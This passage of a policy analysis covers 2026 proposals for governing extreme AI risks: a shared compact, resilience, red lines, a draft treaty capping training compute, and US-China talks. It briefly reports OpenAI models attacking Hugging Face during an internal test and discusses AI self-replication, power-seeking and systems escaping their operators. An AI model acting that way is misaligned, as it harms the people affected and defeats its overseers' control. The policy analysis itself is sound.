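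Trump explained the fear of slowing down when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. How much of its lead a company would lose under a shared rule depends mostly on whether its rivals comply. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one and the rule requires both to spend a month on tests before a release. If both comply, the lead stays at six months, but if only the American company does, it falls to five. The rule would also add less delay for companies that already submit models for government review, as Trump asked them to do voluntarily in a June executive order.

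Kratsios's use of the word "drift" in his speech suggests another fear, that narrow rules will become broad. The Strategic Foresight Group cannot promise that future members will keep its compact narrow. Supporters cite the Geneva Conventions, which governments extended step by step, but a critic could cite the same history as a warning. Some restrictions do become narrower, however. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online, but the final law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Courts and presidents likewise rolled back American restrictions on encryption software. Those corrections happened within one country, whereas changing a treaty takes the consent of other governments.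 A country can still leave a treaty, as the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban show.

Komaitis replies more generally to advocates of national control that rivalry makes talks more necessary. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, they settled few disputes, but they showed that dialogue could begin before trust existed. Like the Strategic Foresight Group, Komaitis wants national rules to be compatible, not identical. Rivalry is a good reason to hold talks but a weaker reason to sign an agreement, because a country loses less by talking to a rival that cheats than by keeping an agreement the rival breaks.

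### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organisations. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will not get new drugs much sooner if clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how regulators could make testing faster, whereas others ignore the obstacle or treat it as fixed. The essay announced a research organisation, STABL, and called resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made resilience central to their approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

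A company may need years to rebuild its work around AI, but an attacker can start at once, so slow adoption by organisations does not make AI safe, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that it does. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools improved security. They admit that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

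In cybersecurity, they would use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which currently lack the means to defend themselves. They would also pay security experts to report flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. In biosecurity, they would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find the gaps before terrorists do. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

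The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does not estimate what this programme would cost. The programme would need a government that can pass budgets and coordinate agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that Washington is not known for doing this well, so they want to reform institutions as well as fund defences. The neglect they describe seems real, since Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

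Kapoor and Narayanan think that rules on developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Nuclear controls have held, at enormous cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop an ability from spreading would have to license new models, then restrict open weights, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. Even then, a discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

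Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of how AI might enable a large terrorist attack, told the Harvard Gazette that developers of closed models can make them very secure against misuse if they use all the available safeguards, but that open-weight models are hard to safeguard. Common rules could therefore do a lot to prevent misuse of carelessly run closed models, but much less to prevent misuse of open ones.

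Parts of the compact are in effect resilience measures. Hospitals and banks could learn from the incident exchange what to defend against, and the insurance facility could help to pay for recovery. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency and auditing, and regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that can give defenders time to prepare. They would object to the accord's ban on models that enable weapons of mass destruction if governments enforced it through licences or a ban on open weights. They ask anyone who proposes such restrictions to say where they would stop, which the accord does not specify.

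In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues propose investing in both resilience and diplomacy, as well as in technology that would let countries verify agreements without trusting each other.

Resilience has a political advantage over the compact because a country can start building it alone. A government that hardens its own power grid keeps most of the benefit, whatever its rivals do. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper published the day the compact was launched, argues that countries well prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that won the initial race. That argument should also appeal to people who favor national control. But resilience protects least against the dangers that most worry the Strategic Foresight Group. Hardened networks might slow down a system that had escaped its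 operators, but a recovery plan would not help after an irreversible disaster.

### Would common rules protect the leading companies?

In New Delhi, Kratsios also said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. Rules can entrench incumbents because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If the required tests cost $10 million, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $5 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the meetings where the tests are written.

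*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global standards in September. They may sincerely want such rules and still benefit from them. But three weeks earlier, AI bosses and American officials had asked the G20 not to regulate, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. This suggests that not every large company expects rules to protect it.

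Supporters of common rules reply that a high threshold exempts small developers. Under the threshold Waslekar proposed, a university laboratory or a start-up with a few hundred chips would have nothing to submit. The reply is convincing for those developers, but the exemption would not help a well-funded newcomer, perhaps an Indian company trying to catch up, which would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. It also would not help small companies that build on other developers' open-weight models if the compact led those developers to keep their weights private. Governments could reduce the first problem by paying for newcomers' tests, but that would not restore access to the models these small companies rely on.

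### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much sovereignty countries should give up for a safer world, which evidence will not settle. Other parts depend on facts that can be checked. The argument for national control is much weaker if governments can tell that a rival has skipped its promised tests without sending inspectors. It is also weaker if those tests take days and the American lead is many months.

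The case for resilience depends largely on how long a dangerous ability stays inside closed models before it appears in one that anybody can download. If the gap is a few months, rules on developers mainly give defenders more time to prepare. The compact would be much more valuable if governments could extend the gap to several years. Kapoor and his colleagues are also more confident in recovery than the Strategic Foresight Group is, so their case depends too on which of the four extreme risks a prepared society could survive.

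If the American and Chinese governments already require their companies to take similar precautions, the compact would not slow either side much, but it would also add less protection than its supporters hope.

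## The case for binding limits stronger than the compact

Many people share the Strategic Foresight Group's fears but want governments to go much further than the compact would. Some want a treaty with inspectors, and others want governments to limit the training of new models as well as their release. Most of their proposals predate the compact, so they are alternatives to it rather than responses.

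### The red lines call

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories included Mary Robinson and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI.

The call itself lists no bans, but its organisers gave examples, which the Greek site InfoCom (2025) sets out. Governments would forbid anyone to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, score citizens on their behaviour or carry out mass surveillance. They would also restrict the systems themselves, by forbidding anyone to develop one that makes it easier to produce weapons of mass destruction, or one that copies or greatly improves itself without explicit human approval. Operators would have to be able to shut a system down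 immediately if they lost control of it.

The compact's accord has much in common with the campaign's proposals on weapons and loss of control. The campaign differs mainly in calling for independent audits and an international body to oversee compliance. Its list is also longer, which gives each government more reasons to refuse. According to the Ukrainian site Mezha, Trump administration intelligence officials had already complained that AI companies would not let them use models for domestic surveillance.

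Campaigners would make developers prove in advance that a system will stay within the limits. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that this requires precise definitions. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, because testers can see whether a system has copied itself. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a system may ask for more computing power to finish its user's task. The post concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove compliance. Taken literally, the rule would therefore keep many of today's chatbots off the market. The post argues that developers should redesign such systems, as the builder of an unsafe nuclear plant would have to.

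The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, which is less than four weeks away. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and asked UN members to explore a new institution, but their statement is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Governments and seven companies backed a text in Paris on 9 November, but it came with no announced timetable or sanctions, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

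### A cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop the most capable models from getting better. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

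The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation in each training run. The last column below shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. Together, these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Computation in one run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOPs | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPs | Inspectors approve and monitor the run | A week to two years |
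| Above 10^24 FLOPs | Ban | More than two years |
| Retraining a finished model with more than 10^23 FLOPs | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The ban begins at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation at which Waslekar would call a model high-risk. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models of that size, but nobody could train a new one without a special exemption. The coalition could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so a separate limit on retraining would try to stop anyone from improving them much.

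Verification relies on the chips, which are expensive, specialised and easier to find than software. It would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site and gives the coalition a register of the chips.
2. Countries update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The coalition must approve each move.
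3. Before a run in the middle band, the developer reports its code, its data and the computation it expects to use.
4. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the developer is using only approved methods. Both must agree in writing before training starts.
5. The coalition can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a halt if it sees worrying abilities.

Small clusters would escape this system, but they are less of a concern because they are slow. According to the table, someone with 16 chips would have to run them without a break for two years to reach the banned level. Linking several small clusters would shorten the time, so the draft also forbids owners to network chips in ways that get round the limit.

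A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep making AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOPs could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

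Advocates of the stronger limits openly acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. A country that openly broke the agreement might build a dangerous system quickly, since the chips would still exist. Detecting the violation would not stop it, so the coalition would have to resort to sanctions or stronger measures. The numerical limits are guesses, and the advocates acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the plan.

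American officials who object to China's influence over global standards would find binding limits far worse than the compact, because a Chinese inspector could veto an American company's training run. The authors accept this because they think a halt by one country would achieve little. A Chinese company might catch up after about six months of an American pause. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

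### A convention with a joint laboratory

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that would not require governments to settle everything at once. In a framework convention, countries first agree on goals and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The UN's climate convention works this way.

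The first AI protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort systems into four tiers:

- **Negligible risk:** countries make their own rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence that meets common standards, which could include outside testing and protection of the model weights.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
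- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist.

The joint laboratory is meant to end the race that gives companies and countries a reason to neglect safety. It would also put the most powerful systems in one place, so its security and choice of projects would matter a great deal. Four other bodies would make political decisions, assess the science, set and enforce standards, and settle disputes.

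Other protocols could cover sharing the benefits of AI and preventing concentrations of power. The compact does not address concentrated power, and Waslekar himself identified poorer countries' desire for access to AI as an obstacle to global governance. A broader convention could offer those countries something in return for accepting safety rules. But negotiating over income, access and military AI as well as safety could take much longer, which is the argument for negotiating a safety protocol first.

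Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments choose how much danger to accept, much as nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists would then decide which tier a system belongs in, and regulators would follow the more cautious estimates when the scientists disagreed. But the plan needs a way to estimate a system's risk before it is built, and they admit that the methods for doing this are at an early stage.

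### The 2026 calls to slow down

Some employees of the companies now also want stronger controls. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

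The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This helps explain why people who disagree about the danger could sign the same letter. One Google employee who signed thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

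Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, and on 30 November he published an outline for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the outline would require frontier companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a new model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

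Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A longer wait would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model influenced its successor. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

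None of this amounts to a general pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). A pause would stop advanced development for a time. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose one until federal rules are in place. A cap allows training up to a fixed size, but the draft treaty's cap is so low that it would also stop work at the frontier. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, which a company could exceed if its safeguards had improved enough. He does not specify in his essay where those limits should be.

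Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection does not apply to a pause that China also joins. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply. Scher and colleagues reject the claim that companies can build it safely, and this explains more of their disagreement with Amodei than China does.

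Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed a slower pace. In September, Amodei proposed coordinating with China while keeping controls on chip exports. According to the newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

### Release or training?

The compact would apply mainly when a company is about to release a model, and a test at that point would not protect against the dangers of unreleased models. Thieves may already have copied the weights by then, and they could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model can also do harm inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. And a company might never release its best model, but use it to build a better one.

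The accord's wording on loss of control could in principle cover an unreleased model, but somebody would have to test the model before the company began using it, and foreign governments would have to trust the result. This is hard even among people who want to cooperate. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The companies would presumably give foreign inspectors even less access than they give these evaluators.

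Limits on training have a different weakness, because they apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Like Amodei, Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities than computation, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict abilities before training. Their cap on computation would therefore stop many harmless models too. Amodei's plan would allow more harmless models, but regulators might discover a dangerous ability only after the model existed and somebody could steal it. The case for a cap is strongest for models that could do irreversible damage before anyone had finished testing them.

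### Can a modest agreement grow?

Supporters of the compact can reply that governments might sign a modest agreement soon and strengthen it later. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full treaty, because arms control has usually developed in stages.

In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I to freeze the number of their strategic nuclear missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. The freeze was weak because both could fit more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. But they kept negotiating, and under START I in 1991 each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

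The Biological Weapons Convention, which also opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapon but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the convention still had no inspectors fifty years after it took effect. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats.

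Two treaties are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that limits work better on things that can be counted. Missile launchers are large and easy to count, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. AI falls somewhere between the two, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The compact might therefore have a better chance of growing if its members also agreed to declare their largest chip clusters, as navies declared their warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. This register would not limit anything at first, but later negotiators could use its counts to set limits.

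Time is a bigger problem for the gradual approach. Getting from SALT I to START I took 19 years, but the employees who signed the July letter think their companies may already be close to automating AI research. More chips will also spread around the world in the meantime, which would make a later cap harder to verify.

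## Whether governments are in fact converging

A modest agreement can come quickly only if governments are already close to one, and the Strategic Foresight Group says they are. ICT4Peace's launch notice says eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are "increasingly adopting complementary approaches" to extreme risks. It also makes the weaker claim that national laws and policies "can create" convergence. ICT4Peace's account of the launch describes convergence as the proposed solution, a framework in which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Convergence therefore refers to a trend, a possibility and a goal, and only the trend can be checked against what governments are doing now.

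### What would count

Governments might converge only in naming the same dangers. They might publish similar texts that recommend the same precautions without requiring them. They might require developers by law to take those precautions. Or they might practise mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The United States and the EU do something like this for drug factories, relying on each other's inspections.

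Shared worries would be enough to start negotiations on the compact. But the compact would need binding duties, or something close to them, to work, since national authorities are supposed to enforce it. Its principle of interoperability also suggests mutual recognition.

### The legal status of the evidence

The table covers the main instruments that the group's summary and the Forbes article reprinted by GCSP rely on. Where these sources name no specific text for a country, the table lists that country's main national instrument.

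| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force, but voluntary for developers |
| United States | California's SB 53 | State law in force |
| United States | New York's RAISE Act | State law, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| United States | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Regulation in force |
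| China | Framework from TC260, a national standards committee | Guidance |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory–Concordia framework | Laboratory's own framework |
| EU | AI Act | Law in force, with some duties postponed |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Guidance |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Draft law, approved by the Senate only |
| South Africa | National AI policy framework (2024) | Draft policy |
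| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Law in force |
| UAE | G42 framework | Company's own framework |

The two accounts of the evidence contradict each other on Brazil and South Korea. According to the article that GCSP reprinted, both "have passed laws", but according to Strategic Foresight Group's summary, both are "developing legislative approaches". The article seems to be right about South Korea, and the summary about Brazil. South Korea's parliament passed its act in December 2024, and the act took effect in January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also pass it before the president can sign it. The claim that Brazil has passed a law probably refers to the Senate's vote. A final vote since the summer seems unlikely, because Brazil held a presidential election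 in October.

The same article credits China and the UAE with publishing "frontier risk frameworks". G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, wrote the Emirati one, and the best-known Chinese one comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. These frameworks are some evidence of official thinking, because the laboratory has state backing and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. But their publishers can rewrite them at any time, and the Shanghai framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

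The article understates the EU's regulation by grouping it with India as having "issued guidance", although it mentions the AI Act's obligations further down. The act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the EU has postponed the act's "high-risk" duties by 16 months. This delay has little to do with extreme risks, because "high-risk" in the act mostly means uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

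South Africa is the weakest case, because the group's summary mentions it only as a large market whose buying power could influence developers. India's guidelines are more substantial, but they advise against a separate AI law for now.

China is hard to classify. Its 2023 measures bind companies that offer generative AI to the public, and some must pass a security assessment, but the measures deal mostly with content and data. The TC260 framework covers dangers much closer to the group's list, but it is not binding. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which experts noted that risk categories from the international AI safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. This is good evidence that the texts are becoming more alike, but it does not show that a Chinese company must keep a dangerous model off the market.

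Of the eight, only the EU and South Korea clearly have binding duties aimed at the most capable models across their whole territory. California has such duties too, and a simple count of governments understates its importance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so one state law covers much of the world's frontier development.

### What Congress has and has not done

Federal policy is weaker than California's. President Trump's June order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing and expressly rules out compulsory licensing, though the Forbes article presents it as a template for testing. A later president could also revoke the order.

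The article's other federal evidence was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It has not become law, and Trahan is now promoting a revised version of her own FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that the newsletter Transformer published in December 2026, compares that bill with two others:

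| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

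All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any of them would take American law well beyond the voluntary order and closer to the compact. But none had passed by 4 December, and sponsors must reintroduce any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

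The Forbes article was right in July that Congress was debating the subject, and the debate has since become more ambitious. But Congress is still only debating, and the United States hosts most of the leading developers.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argued just before the next attempt at talks that China had changed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his own company's.

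The United States also had a new reason to talk. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point that led the two governments to restart talks.

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed a vaguer "intergovernmental dialogue". The Forbes article treated Bessent's protocol as a sign that even these two rivals were converging. The protocol did reflect a shared worry about terrorists and criminals, but it offered no protection against dangerous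 conduct by the two governments or their companies.

American specialists disagreed about how much to ask of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking too much. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards, with neither country making its precautions conditional on the other's. They thought the talks should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms.

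Their model shows how convergence could happen without a compact. If each government tests its models because it fears what could happen if it doesn't, it has no reason to stop when its rival cheats. The weakness is that parallel action covers only the precautions each country would take anyway, not those it would accept only if its rival did too.

Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in September and called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to The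 Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The incident channel is the most concrete agreement on AI between the two countries this year. It resembles the incident exchange, one of the compact's pillars, but has only two members.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries' approaches to challenges "will not always converge", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

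The two presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent then announced in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was an American lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement covers more than the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons, since it applies to all major military operations. But unlike that declaration, which was public and joint, it is known mainly from Bessent's interview.

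Trump's comments that week seem to conflict. He told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Yet Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The two remarks are consistent if Trump objects to worldwide rules but will consider a deal between the two leaders. That would support the group's belief that rivals can cooperate on extreme risks. It would also hurt the prospects for a global compact, because Washington and Beijing might settle what they can between themselves and see no need for a wider agreement.

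### A common forum and rival clubs

In the wider diplomacy of 2026, governments gained more places to discuss AI but came little closer to common rules. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in June, they invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. Their talks touched on sharing information about incidents, but the declaration that Tanner and colleagues describe in most detail concerned children's safety online. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, although it had been updated for their ministers' meeting only weeks before.

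The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July was the first AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent working-level officials, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

In the months before, the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. This is a problem for the Strategic Foresight Group's claim, which is about governments, and it fits Waslekar's earlier worry that richer and poorer countries want different things from AI governance. A government that ranks capacity-building first can still fear an AI-designed pathogen, but it will probably want something in return for signing a safety agreement.

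Governments now at least have a common scientific source. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, presented its first report at the meeting. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told UN News' *Africa* that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and that the world lacks the right tools to govern it.

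The experts at the Brookings discussion thought the UN report and the international AI safety report had helped different forums converge on a similar list of risks. Their list was broader than the group's because it included job losses and deepfake harassment as well as biological threats and cyberattacks. The account of the discussion summarizes anonymous remarks, so it is better evidence of informed opinion than of government policy. The UN dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

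Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, took a different view from the group on the day of the proposal's launch. Comparing AI with nuclear technology, she wrote, "There are no such agreed principles between global powers on AI", according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Both statements can be true, because officials may share the same fears in private, or write them into separate national documents, long before their governments agree on a principle.

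Meanwhile, the United States and China have each been forming their own groups of countries. In June the American-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, grew to 24 signatories, including the EU. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a related statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July with 29 signatories. Xi said there that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", and later offered the BRICS countries a shared open-source community. The Brookings experts noted that China's organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and regarded it as more of a show than a set of commitments.

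These clubs are the main evidence for the divide in the Brookings title. They compete to supply the world with AI, and neither exists mainly to prevent catastrophes, so the divide does not directly refute the group's claim. But it makes the next steps harder. The Brookings experts thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A developer might then have to pass different tests in each bloc, even if both blocs feared the same failures.

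### The countries most willing to sign

The political leaders' September call for mandatory testing appears to be the joint statement by 20 countries and the EU. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) identifies Norway and Finland as its leaders and describes all the signatories as arguably "middle powers". The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE. The UAE's signature is better evidence for the group's case than G42's framework, because it carries at least the government's name. But most of the countries asking for controls are not home to the developers the controls would cover.

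The G20 could narrow that gap, since its members include all the group's examples except the UAE. It has not done so this year, while the United States holds its presidency. American officials and AI bosses asked it in September not to regulate. Its leaders will meet in Miami later this month. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

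Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year and wants to use it very differently. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said controlling AI would be the presidency's main goal, and that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. He told MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

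Burnham's plan may matter more to the group's proposal than anything the proposal's supporters have done since July. A head of government backs the plan, and it has a forum and a date. It has no agreed text yet, so it could include ideas from the Geneva report. But the G20 works by consensus, so a single government could weaken or block the text.

### Is a crisis necessary?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubted that persuasion would get governments this far. The paper describes a deadlock in which the United States has no incentive to restrain the companies that give it its lead, and rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses. New laws and voluntary codes may then only reflect the deadlock. In Chatham House's view, a lasting system may emerge only when inaction becomes clearly more politically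 damaging than coordination.

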